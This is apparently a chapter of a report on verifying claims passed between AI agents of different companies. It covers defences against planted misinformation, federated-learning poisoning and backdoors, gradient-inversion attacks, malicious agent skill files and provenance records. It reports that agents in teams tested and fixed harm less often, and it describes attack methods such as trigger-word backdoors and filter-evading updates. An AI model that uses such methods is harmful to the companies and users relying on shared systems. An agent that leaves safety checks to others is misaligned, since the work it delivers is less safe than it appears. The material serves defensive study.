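
1. ARGUS places the correcting agent on the connections that carry the most important routes through the team.
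2. The correcting agent examines each message sentence by sentence, compares doubtful statements with what its model knows, and rewrites those it considers false with an explanation meant to persuade the recipient.
3. It infers what the false statements are trying to achieve. In the next round, ARGUS moves it to the connections whose messages best match that goal.

The researchers tested ARGUS on 108 tasks, with false arguments planted in an agent's instructions, its tools or a shared database. Without an attack, teams completed 87.5% of their tasks. Averaged over four models, the attacks reduced the completion rate to about 71%, and ARGUS raised it to 78%, recovering a little under half of the loss. The paper's headline gain of 10.33% appears to be relative, since the difference is about seven percentage points. A language model also scored the final answers from 0 to 10 on how closely they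 matched the attacker's aim. ARGUS lowered the average score from 4.7 to 3.4.

ARGUS lost most of its benefit against false instructions when the correcting agent stayed in place. Telling that agent the true facts improved the score only slightly, which suggests that finding the right messages and persuading the recipients were harder than recognising the falsehoods.

ARGUS would be of limited use in the valve order. It corrects statements that contradict a model's existing knowledge, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that time-sensitive information would need other defences. It also has to read and rewrite messages throughout the team, and the manufacturer can't do that to messages between the supplier and the freight company. But the purchasing agent could borrow its idea of considering a message's goal. If a company's claim leads straight to a more expensive service from that company,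 the claim deserves a check even if the wording doesn't look suspicious.

### When each agent leaves the checking to another

All these checks depend on an agent carrying them out. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

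The teams' programs usually missed more cases than a single agent's, and a more capable model does not guarantee a more careful team. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent, compared with 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and only about one with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

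The agents in teams tested the finished sepsis program less often, found harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they found. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but they explained the recommender results less well. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and able to change any part of it.

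Agents of different operators could fail in the same way. The supplier's agent may assume the freight agent has checked the port notice, and the purchasing agent may assume the supplier's agent has. The study doesn't show how large this problem would be between companies, because it tested cooperative Claude agents with a common manager and shared files, and it measured how they balanced safety against cost, not whether they checked claims. Competing interests might make agents more suspicious, or they might give the supplier a reason not to check a claim that raises its price.

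The remedy would also have to change, because no one can appoint an agent with authority over both companies' systems. But the manufacturer can at least make one of its own agents responsible for verifying any claim that adds more than a set amount to an order, even if others have already checked it.

### What distrust costs

Checking a claim takes time and money, and the value of a check depends on the decision it informs. With a 31% chance of a closure (4/13 before rounding), the purchasing agent would decline air freight and face an expected loss of 4/13 × $60,000, or about $18,460. If it could first find out for certain whether the port would be closed, it would buy air freight only in that case, at an expected cost of about $8,620. The check is therefore worth up to about $9,800, provided the answer arrives while there is still space on the plane. If the sums at stake were a hundredth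 as large, the check would be worth up to about $98, and having an employee phone the port might cost almost as much.

Distrust also makes agents reject true claims. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues removed detected copies before a model judged each claim. This cut phi4's acceptance of copied lies from around 60% to 9%, and its acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of copied lies fell by a similar amount, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

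A general instruction to be sceptical can worsen the judgement of a model that already weighs evidence well. Shao and colleagues told models exactly how a set of reports depended on one another, then added an instruction to count each source only once. When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without the instruction. When given the instruction, they followed it, discarded useful evidence and were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The same instruction helped the weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were true copies. Operators should therefore test such an instruction on their own agents before adopting it.

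How strongly an agent needs to believe a claim also depends on what it would do in response. Paying $28,000 for air freight required a probability of at least 47%. If the supplier's agent warns that a batch of valves may leak, and a test costs $100 while a leak would cost $50,000, the test is worthwhile if the probability of a leak is above 0.2%. An agent that ignores every claim it considers unlikely would miss that warning, even though acting on it costs only $100.

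## What does federated learning show about pooling knowledge without full trust?

A purchasing agent can check a claim about a port against the port's own notice. Knowledge pooled from many companies is harder to check, because the contributions are mixed together and nobody sees the data behind them. Researchers in federated learning have worked on this problem since 2016. Their methods for preventing leaks and limiting bad contributions were designed for numbers, and only some work for the memories, lessons and skill files that agents exchange.

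### A shared defect detector

Suppose several valve makers want software that finds cracks in photographs of castings. Each has too few pictures of rare defects to train a good model alone, but sharing the pictures would show competitors how often its castings fail. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, faced a similar problem with phones, whose users' photos and typing were too private to collect. In their method, federated averaging, a coordinator and the participants repeat four steps:

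1. The coordinator sends every participant the current model.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own data.
3. Each participant returns the changed model and keeps the data.
4. The coordinator averages the returned models, giving more weight to participants with more data.

The last step follows the formula

w(t+1) = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ(t+1),

where wₖ(t+1) is the model that participant k returns in round t+1, nₖ is its number of training examples, and n is the total number of examples. Suppose three valve makers have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 pictures, and one parameter of their models has the values 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0 after training. The new shared value is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.58.

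The participants must start each round from the same model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two models that had started from different random values, the result was much worse than either model, but when the two shared a starting point, the average was better than both. Most agents from different developers cannot use this method because their underlying models differ in size and structure and have no matching parameters to average.

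The coordinator also can't see how many pictures a participant has. A valve maker that claims 60,000 when it has 6,000 gets far more influence over the result, so the group needs to limit how much influence any one member can have.

### Poisoned updates

A participant's update is the difference between the model it returns and the one it received. In an example with a single parameter and five equally weighted valve makers, four honest makers send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a hostile one sends 10.

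| Method | Combined update |
|---|---|
| Mean | 2.8 |
| Median | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean (drop the highest and lowest, average the rest) | 1.03 |

The hostile maker has nearly tripled the mean and could move it any distance by submitting a larger number. The median stays within the range of the honest updates as long as fewer than half the participants are hostile. The trimmed mean does too if it drops at least as many values from each end as there are hostile participants. Methods like these are called robust aggregation.

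A real model has millions of parameters, and the median and trimmed mean treat each one separately. A method called Krum compares whole updates instead. If there are n updates and at most f of them are hostile, Krum gives update uᵢ the score

s(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²,

where the sum covers the n − f − 2 other updates closest to uᵢ. It then keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With five updates and one attacker, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0² + 0.1² = 0.01, while the hostile 10 scores 8.9² + 9² = 160.21, so Krum picks 1.0.

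Krum's guarantee holds only if n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of members and f is the number of attackers. Five valve makers can therefore tolerate one attacker but would need at least seven members to tolerate two.

### Backdoors and unusual but honest data

All three methods assume that a harmful update looks different from the others. Suppose buyers use the detector to inspect deliveries, and one valve maker wants its cracked castings to pass. It trains its copy to match the others at finding cracks, except in castings stamped with a small star. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Most of the maker's update resembles the honest ones because it comes from ordinary learning. Tests on ordinary photographs miss the backdoor because none of the castings has a star.

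Attackers can also shape an update to pass the filter. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that estimate how much honest updates vary and keep the harmful change within that range. If the hostile maker sends 0.9 instead of 10, the trimmed mean falls only from 1.03 to 0.97. A shift this small can still do damage when it affects many parameters and recurs in every round. Other attacks use triggers that are rare in the data, such as unusual handwriting, so that honest participants have few examples that would correct the model. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) lists further attacks that optimise the poisoned update against particular filters.

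Honest participants can look suspicious too. Suppose one member casts bronze valves for ships, with pores that steel valves don't have. Its honest update might be 3.0 where the others are near 1.0, and a filter that removes it will produce a detector that misses defects in bronze. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared methods of combining updates on image data spread unevenly over 1,000 participants. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, the median 84.2% and Krum 46.9%. Krum scored low because it keeps only one participant's update in each round. A variant that averages several selected updates reached 86.2%.

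The milder methods therefore reduce overall accuracy only slightly, though an average over all pictures can hide a large loss on one member's bronze valves. A filter strict enough to catch the star would probably exclude more of the updates trained on bronze valves, because it measures only how far each update is from the rest.

### How much poisoning should companies expect?

Early research may have overstated the danger. Shejwalkar and colleagues pointed out that published attacks assumed the attacker controlled 20 to 50% of participants. For a phone keyboard with a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. They considered 0.1% realistic for attackers who can only corrupt training data, and 0.01% for those who can also alter updates. At those levels, the first kind of attack lowered the accuracy of plain averaging on the image data from 86.6% to 85.1%, and the second lowered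 it to 82.9%. The study covered only attacks meant to make the model worse overall, so it didn't test backdoors.

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors with 100 participants, 10 of whom the coordinator picked at random each round. They calculated that an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 to get at least four hostile participants in 99% of rounds. When only 1 to 10% of participants were hostile, backdoors that had worked almost everywhere under ideal conditions became unstable, even though the coordinator used plain averaging with no filter. On hospital records, one attack still worked consistently and three others mostly failed. On shopping records, an attack that succeeded also ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, which would have exposed it. Several attacks on image and text models remained effective.

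These results are only partly reassuring for valve makers. In a group of ten companies, one dishonest member is already 10% of the group, and every company takes part in every round, so random selection offers no protection. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that altered updates are still unlikely between companies, because the members are bound by contracts and maintain their software professionally. They did not test this judgement about incentives. A company that would lose a large customer if the detector found cracks in its valves might still alter its updates.

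When researchers assume a capable attacker, filters do much worse. *SoK* tested 15 attacks against 17 defences. The table shows averages for the plain mean and four of the defences, on handwritten digits and small photographs.

| Method | Accuracy under attacks on the updates, digits | The same, photographs | Success of targeted attacks, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% |
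| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% |

FLTrust did best in all three columns. Its coordinator trains on a small dataset of its own and gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction to its own update. A valve consortium could build this dataset from a few hundred castings that an independent laboratory has inspected. But the members would have to agree on the laboratory, and updates trained on bronze valves would get less weight if it had inspected only steel ones.

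*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. One or two hostile participants out of 20 could defeat most of the defences it tested, and eight could defeat all of them.

Contracts also don't protect against poisoned data that honest members pick up by accident. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) had ten honest participants train a language model on data that included poisoned examples, as might happen if they had all used the same public dataset. The trigger for the backdoor could be an ordinary word such as "Firstly". With 2% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked in more than 70% of cases, and with 10% it worked in 93 to almost 100%. Krum kept the success rate close to zero while fewer than half the participants had poisoned data, but failed once a majority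 did. Valve makers that buy labelled pictures from the same supplier could all end up with poisoned data without any of them cheating.

Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms, and 11 of them offer no safeguard against poisoning, so many companies would have to add their own.

### Can the coordinator reconstruct the pictures?

Federated learning keeps the raw data with each participant, but the updates they share depend on that data. McMahan and colleagues already noted that an update to a simple text model can reveal exactly which words a user has typed. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) showed that larger models have the same problem. Their attack uses gradients, the numbers that show how each parameter should change to reduce the model's error. The attacker starts with a random picture, calculates its gradient, and adjusts the picture until its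 gradient matches the one the participant sent. In their tests, this recovered pictures pixel by pixel and texts word by word.

In some models, an attacker can recover training data with simple division. Suppose the valve makers train on sensor readings instead of pictures, and a neuron in the first layer computes w · x + b, where x is the list of readings, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If the neuron is active, the gradient is δx for the weights and δ for the constant, so dividing the first by the second gives x. For a casting with a test pressure of 16 bar and a wall 4.2 mm thick, and with δ = 0.5, the gradients are (8, 2.1) and 0.5. Anyone who sees them can calculate 8 / 0.5 = 16 and 2.1 / 0.5 = 4.2.

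When an update covers many castings, the division gives only a blend of their records. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest coordinator can separate the blend by altering the model it sends out. In the altered model, the neurons in the first layer all compute the same weighted sum but become active at different thresholds. If only one record lies between two neighbouring thresholds, the difference between the two neurons' rescaled gradients contains that record alone. The coordinator moves the thresholds each round until a mathematical test confirms that it has isolated every record. In an experiment with census data, the attack recovered exact copies of all 2,048 of a participant's records within 11 rounds.

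A coordinator that follows the rules learns much less from pictures. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, attacked modern image models under conditions that favoured the attacker, including updates based on a single picture. Their attacks recovered no recognisable content from most of the models. They recovered a rough outline from one model, but not when the update covered two pictures. The attacks also failed on three models that locate objects in pictures, a task similar to finding cracks, when participants trained them in the usual way. The attacks succeeded on some models, including older designs, models adapted to small pictures and one object detector trained in an unusual mode.

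The two studies disagree less than it seems, because they test different conditions. Valadi and colleagues assume an honest coordinator and study pictures, while Diana and colleagues assume a dishonest one and mainly study tables of numbers with a simple network. Valadi and colleagues add that participants can detect a tampered model, but Diana and colleagues say that an attacker can give the altered weights a realistic distribution, and in their study participants accept the model without checking it. Valve makers that pool pictures through a coordinator they trust probably face a small risk of reconstruction. If they pool sensor readings through a competitor, they should expect it to be able to read them. Text is less well studied, but *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) cites attacks that recover it from language models' gradients.

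Uncertainty about this risk has already affected a real project. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, Sweden's data protection authority concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct. The project ended without an extension. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that participants assess the risks.

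### Secure aggregation

The coordinator needs only the total of the updates, so the participants can hide the individual ones. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes the standard method, secure aggregation. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose valve makers A, B and C have updates of 3, 5 and 7. A and B share the secret number 1, A and C share 4, and B and C share 3.

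| Valve maker | Update | Masks | What the coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | + 1 + 4 | 8 |
| B | 5 | − 1 + 3 | 7 |
| C | 7 | − 4 − 3 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The masks cancel in the sum, so the coordinator gets the correct total of 15. Real systems use very large random numbers, so that a masked value reveals nothing about the original. They also need a way to remove leftover masks if a participant loses its connection. Secure aggregation can't protect C if A and B work together, because they can subtract their own 3 and 5 from the total.

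The masks also stop the filters from working. The true median is 5, but the median of the masked values is 7. If C sent a hostile update of 100, the coordinator would receive 93. It couldn't discard that number as an outlier, because an honest value with a different mask might look the same. Even if it guessed correctly and removed C's value, the masks that A and B share with C would no longer cancel.

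Secure aggregation conflicts with robust aggregation because it hides the individual updates that robust aggregation has to compare. Of the 14 platforms Chen and colleagues list, seven offer secure aggregation and three offer a filter such as Krum. Only two, IBM FL and Flower, offer both, and the list doesn't show whether users can apply them together.

### Checking updates without seeing them

Cryptography can reduce the conflict by letting each participant prove in zero knowledge that its update lies within an agreed range, just as a buyer can prove that its balance is high enough. This would stop an out-of-range update of 100, but not an in-range update of 7 that contains a backdoor.

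*Giskard* (2026) finds an approximate median by asking yes-or-no questions, with the answers counted securely. With updates of 3, 5 and 7, it could go like this:

1. How many updates are at most 5? The total is two, a majority, so the median is at most 5.
2. How many are at most 2? The total is zero, so the median is above 2.
3. How many are at most 4? The total is one, so the median is above 4. For whole numbers, it must be 5.

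Nobody sees which participant gave which answer. Each participant has to prove that its answer is 0 or 1, so a hostile one can change a count by at most one, however extreme its update is. The method needs several questions for every parameter, so a model with millions of parameters needs millions of questions.

*PRoVeFL* (2026) runs Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust on encrypted updates, using two or more servers that have to cooperate to decrypt anything. The valve makers could let their trade association run one server and a customer run the other, but they would have to trust the two not to collude. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* addresses a different risk, that the coordinator filters or averages incorrectly, by requiring it to prove in zero knowledge that it did both properly.

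These systems let a group filter updates without reading them, but the filters still have the same weaknesses. An encrypted version of Krum will still reject the honest bronze-valve updates and may still accept the star.

### Differential privacy

The published total can also reveal something about the participants, especially to someone who compares the totals with and without one of them. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. In its simplest form, a method M satisfies it if

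P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for every set of possible results S and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one contribution. With ε = 1, changing one contribution can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy. The contribution can be a single picture or everything a company supplies. Protecting single pictures costs less accuracy but may still reveal how often a company's castings fail.

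Suppose the valve makers limit every update to the range from 0 to 10. Replacing one update can then change the total by at most 10, and a common method adds noise to the total with a typical size of 10 / ε. With ε = 1 and only three makers, the noise shifts the average update by about 3.3, which makes the result useless when the true average is 5. With 1,000 participants, the same noise shifts the average by only about 0.01.

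Differential privacy therefore reduces accuracy much less for a phone keyboard than for a small industry group. Each round also weakens the privacy guarantee unless more noise is added. Under the simplest accounting, 100 rounds with ε = 1 add up to ε = 100, which guarantees almost nothing. Keeping the total at 1 would take 100 times as much noise in each round, though more careful accounting reduces this. The noise is also most likely to hide what only one participant knows, such as the rare defects that were the reason for pooling the pictures.

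The limit on each update also restricts how far a hostile participant can move the average. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that a similar limit, on the overall size of an update, protected large networks of phones about as well as more complicated filters.

### When agents pool lessons

Agents mostly share text, which any language model can read. For example, several freight companies could let their agents pool lessons about customs forms. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) argues that ordinary federated learning isn't enough for this kind of pooling, because much of what an agent has learned is in its memory, tools and skills rather than in its model's parameters. It describes the task as a balance between usefulness, leakage and the amount of communication.

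The easiest principle to carry over from federated learning is that participants don't share their raw records. In *FedAgentKE* (2026), agents built on different frameworks share short lessons from their work but not the full record of it, and performance improved as more agents joined. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), users' agents share procedures, while each user's preferences stay in a separate store. A freight agent could then learn from another company's agent how to fill in a form without learning which airline that company's customers prefer.

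Even a short lesson can leak a secret. "For 10,000 valves going to the factory that stops on 8 March, use the express form" is useful advice about a form, but it also reveals the manufacturer's secret. Researchers can calculate how much noise to add to a number to protect privacy, but they have no comparable rule for a sentence. If the software changes the form's name at random, the lesson becomes wrong.

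Robust aggregation is also harder to apply to sentences, which have no average or median. Software can convert sentences into lists of numbers and measure the distance between them, but "always attach the invoice" and "never attach the invoice" may end up close together because they share most of their words. An outlier may also be right. If four agents report that a form needs a tariff code and a fifth reports that it doesn't, the fifth may be the only one that has used the form since it changed. In *Federated Recommender Agents*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran into a related problem with agents that recommend products. Their main difficulty was deciding which reasoning to adopt from others, since people with similar histories can make different choices.

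Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta (2026), in *Typed Federated Artifacts for the Agentic Web*, make text easier to combine by dividing each lesson into labelled fields. A lesson about a customs form could look like this:

| Field | Example | How the pool can treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | Accepted 46 times out of 50 | Limit it, add noise and average it |
| When to use it | Steel valves shipped by air | Group it with similar entries and keep the majority view |
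| When not to use it | Valves that contain used parts | Keep it as a warning even if few agents report it |
| Template | The order in which to fill in the boxes | Check that it refers to a real form |

They tested this on choosing the right tool from a catalogue of 3,180. Five groups of agents pooled their experience, and a small language model then used the pool to choose a tool for each request. In the main comparison, the model chose correctly in 58.3% of cases when the pool kept the fields separate and in 49.7% when it merged the same content into one block of text. Adding contradictory advice to 60% of the contributions lowered accuracy with separate fields only to 57.5%.

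That result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. The contradictions were general noise and weren't designed to steer agents toward a particular tool. Whether the pool kept or discarded minority views also made no difference, probably because the test requests rarely depended on them. Chakraborty and colleagues describe how to add noise to the statistics and mask names and numbers in the text, but they didn't add the noise in these tests and make no formal privacy claim for the text.

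Pooling also had only a modest advantage over documentation. Across a larger set of requests, the model chose correctly in 55.5% of cases with the pooled experience, 52.8% with only the tools' documentation and 39.4% with one group's experience. Freight companies might therefore get most of the benefit from good documentation.

Keeping minority warnings could also create a new way to cheat. One freight company could add the warning "do not use for urgent goods" to a competitor's booking tool, and a pool that preserves every warning would pass it on.

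### Malicious skill files

The greatest difference between sharing numbers and sharing text is that a single text can do all the damage. In federated averaging, one hostile update among 1,000 has only a small effect if the coordinator limits its size. But an agent that needs help with a form looks up the one skill file that fits, and if that file is malicious, thousands of harmless files elsewhere don't protect the agent.

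Such files already circulate. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. Some stole data and others took control of the agent. One actor, imitating well-known brands, was responsible for 54.1% of the activity. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public repositories on ClawHub, a skill marketplace. Of these, 607 (86.3%) appeared useful but first told the user or agent to install other software. A skill for customs forms might require a "document converter" that steals passwords. Most of the attacks used the same methods as older malicious software, and the files came from a few large campaigns. The two counts can't be added together, because the collections may overlap and the researchers used different methods.

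Nobody controls who joins an open marketplace, so removing a skill or an account has limited effect. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skill listings on ClawHub and found that attackers republished the same skill under new names and authors, the text equivalent of a Sybil attack. Krum and the median work only if the share of hostile participants stays below a limit, which an open marketplace can't guarantee.

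Scanners catch some malicious skills but make mistakes. The scanner in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found 82 skills that hid an attack behind a useful function. Of the flagged skills the researchers could classify, 83% were malicious. Most of the rest were false alarms, and some were security testing tools.

A skill can also be dangerous without being malicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) separates the author's intent from the authority a skill gives an agent. A freight-booking skill written in good faith may need permission to spend money, which a prompt injection could then misuse. A freight company should therefore limit what a skill can do even if it trusts the author, and first run the skill in a test environment without real passwords or money.

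Companies that know one another could still use some of the mathematics. *Giskard*'s yes-or-no counts would also work for the question "Did this lesson work for you?" Ten freight companies could answer in secret and adopt a lesson only after, say, four had confirmed it. A dishonest member could add only one vote, and nobody would learn which companies had used the form. The group would need a fixed list of members with one vote each, and members would have to try the lesson safely before voting. The threshold would also delay or exclude a correct lesson that only one company has had reason to learn, for the same reason that a filter excludes the honest maker of bronze valves.

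## Can a claim be traced to its source after several agents have passed it on?

Federated learning filters a contribution by comparing it with others. The manufacturer had nothing to compare with the freight agent's news about the port, so it needed to know where the news came from. But the supplier's agent passed the news on without naming the freight agent, giving the date of the original notice, or mentioning that nobody had checked the news. A provenance record keeps such details attached to a claim. It can remain intact through several relays, but only if software protects it and the companies involved accept what it reveals about them.

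### A record for the port closure

A provenance record is data attached to a claim that states its source, its evidence and the agents that passed it on. Suppose the freight agent read the port's notice on 21 February and answered the supplier on 27 February, the day the port reopened. The purchasing agent could then receive this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The port is closed until 10 March |
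| Identifier | freight-0227-118 |
| Source | Port authority's notice of 20 February |
| Times | Freight agent read the notice on 21 February and sent the claim on 27 February |
| Evidence | The notice's web address and a hash (fingerprint) of the copy the agent read |
| Support status | Matches the notice; not checked since 21 February |
| Passed on by | Freight agent, then supplier's agent |
| Signatures | Freight company, for the claim and its evidence; supplier, for passing them on |

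The record shows that the evidence is a week old and gives the purchasing agent an address to check before paying $28,000 for air freight, but it doesn't show that the port has reopened.

*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) proposes a fixed scale for a claim's support status: unverified, self-verified, peer-verified, tool-verified or human-verified. Software can act on this status, for instance by holding any payment that depends on an unverified claim. The status also needs a date, because a claim verified by a tool on 21 February may be wrong six days later.

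Records like this matter more as agents write more of what other agents read. Google Cloud points out that readers can hold a person accountable for a page they wrote, but lose that accountability when an agent generates ten thousand entries overnight. Readers then have to judge each entry by explicit signals, starting with the sources the agent used to create it.

### The W3C PROV model

The three companies can exchange records only if they use the same vocabulary. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published one in April 2013. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes provenance with three basic types:

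- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as the notice of 20 February or the freight agent's claim.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, as when the freight agent reads the notice and writes its answer.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity. The term covers people and organisations as well as software.

W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of Betty, a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She can use the provenance data to trace the article to the chart, then to figures grouped by region, and finally to a government dataset. The data also shows that Derek grouped the figures and drew the chart on behalf of a company called Chart Generators Inc., so Betty knows which steps to check and whom to ask.

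In slightly simplified PROV notation, the port closure looks like this:

```
wasDerivedFrom(quote, freight-claim)
wasDerivedFrom(freight-claim, notice-20-feb)
wasGeneratedBy(freight-claim, answer-enquiry)
used(answer-enquiry, notice-20-feb)
wasAssociatedWith(answer-enquiry, freight-agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(freight-agent, freight-company)
```

The first two lines lead from the $13.80 quote back to the notice, and the last two lead to the company responsible for the claim. PROV treats each version of a web page as a separate entity, so if the port replaces its notice on 27 February, the record still points to the old version. Software can then look for a newer one.

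PROV deliberately doesn't specify how to establish that one thing was derived from another. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it. The painter used the paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Similarly, an agent may read ten notices and base its answer on only one.

A claim can also derive from a source that doesn't support it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence tracing, adds "support" and "contradict" to PROV's relations because a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. The old notice influenced the quote, but it was no longer good evidence that the port was closed.

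### How hashes and signatures reveal changes

PROV describes where a claim came from, but doesn't stop anyone from editing the description. Chained hashes make edits visible. Let r₁ be the freight company's part of the record, r₂ the supplier's part, H the hash function, and ‖ the joining of two texts:

h₁ = H(r₁)

h₂ = H(r₂ ‖ h₁)

The freight company signs h₁ and the supplier signs h₂. If the supplier changes "10 March" to "17 March" in r₁, the new hash won't match the freight company's signature. If someone at the manufacturer later edits r₂ to shift the blame to the supplier, the hash of the edited record won't match the supplier's signature. As with a signed Agent Card, these checks work only if the reader knows which keys belong to which company.

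A dispute may start long after the companies have replaced their keys. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) therefore requires companies to keep old public keys and a record of when each was valid. It also warns that a signed time is only the signer's statement. For example, a freight company could write a record on 5 March and date it 27 February.

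An outside ledger makes backdating harder. The IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* describes a service that checks whether a signed statement meets a policy and then records it, much as a notary would. If the freight company had to register its claim at the time it made it, the ledger would show whether the claim was first registered on 5 March.

A record can be missing steps even if all its hashes are intact. *A2A-CaseVerify* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) addresses this by listing the steps that a case must contain. In the test case, which starts with a human doctor, one agent orders a laboratory test, a second supplies the result and a third receives the insurance claim. The software hashes every event and every link between events, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the Merkle root, remains. A later reader can recompute the root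 and check that the required steps are present without access to the companies' systems.

In one test, the researchers removed the laboratory result before computing the hashes. Every hash matched, but the software rejected the case because the list required a laboratory result. The software rejected all 13 altered cases and accepted both intact ones. However, the cases were synthetic, and the researchers had designed each alteration to trigger a particular check. The reader has to get the original root from a trusted source, since someone who can replace both the records and the root can hide any change.

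A marketplace could similarly reject any quote that gives a port closure as a reason but includes no record from whoever reported the closure. A list of required records is practical for routine orders, where companies know in advance which steps to expect.

### What happens to a claim after five relays

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether records help keep a claim's meaning intact. They used only claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted, taken from FEVER, a set of 185,445 statements for checking against Wikipedia. Each claim passed through five agents in turn. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, but none received new evidence to verify the claim with.

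The agents ran on five open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The mixed chain used a different developer's model at each step, always in the same order. In the same-model chains, one model did all five steps, with a separate chain for each model. Every chain ran both with plain text and with a record of the claim's support status, source, evidence and history. The researchers ran each claim three times in every arrangement.

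A separate model compared each output Cᵢ with the original claim C₀. It estimated the probability p that one text implies the other, in both directions. If the output didn't contradict the original, it counted as equivalent when

p(Cᵢ implies C₀) ≥ 0.30 and p(C₀ implies Cᵢ) ≥ 0.30.

If only the first condition held, the agent had added something, as in "The port is closed until 10 March because of a strike." If only the second held, it had left something out, as in "The port is closed." If neither held, the claim was lost. The researchers chose the thresholds using 145 outputs whose labels a person had checked.

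The table shows the results for the mixed chain. The last column gives the share of outputs in which the agent returned its record complete and unchanged.

| Step | Equivalent, text only | Equivalent, with records | Record complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Qwen3 | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2. Gemma 3 | 90.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 3. Llama 3.1 | 79.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 4. Mistral | 41.6% | 95.8% | 64.6% |
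| 5. Granite 3.3 | 31.3% | 95.7% | 99.9% |

Without records, fewer than a third of the final outputs still meant the same as the original. Agents added something to the claim in 28.9% of cases, contradicted it in 20.7%, lost it in 12.3% and shortened it in 6.7%.

Same-model chains changed the claims less. The share of equivalent outputs fell from 74.7% after the first step to 62.7% after the fifth without records, and from 98.1% to 97.0% with them. Most of the loss without records came at the first step, perhaps because a model changes text less when it is already in that model's style. A chain of agents from different developers would not have that advantage.

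The models in the mixed chain always ran in the same order, so the largest drop, which came at Mistral's step, could be due to the model itself, its position in the chain or what the earlier models had done to the text. Mistral damaged more than a third of the records it handled. Granite's 99.9% measures only whether it returned the record it received, so it doesn't show that the damaged records were repaired.

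The benefit may also come partly from the format. Agents without records had to write a summary, while agents with records returned the claim in a labelled field, which may have encouraged them to copy it. In the first three steps with records, the measured change in meaning was 0.000, so the agents probably copied the claims almost word for word. A fair comparison would need a third group that used the same fields but received no information about sources.

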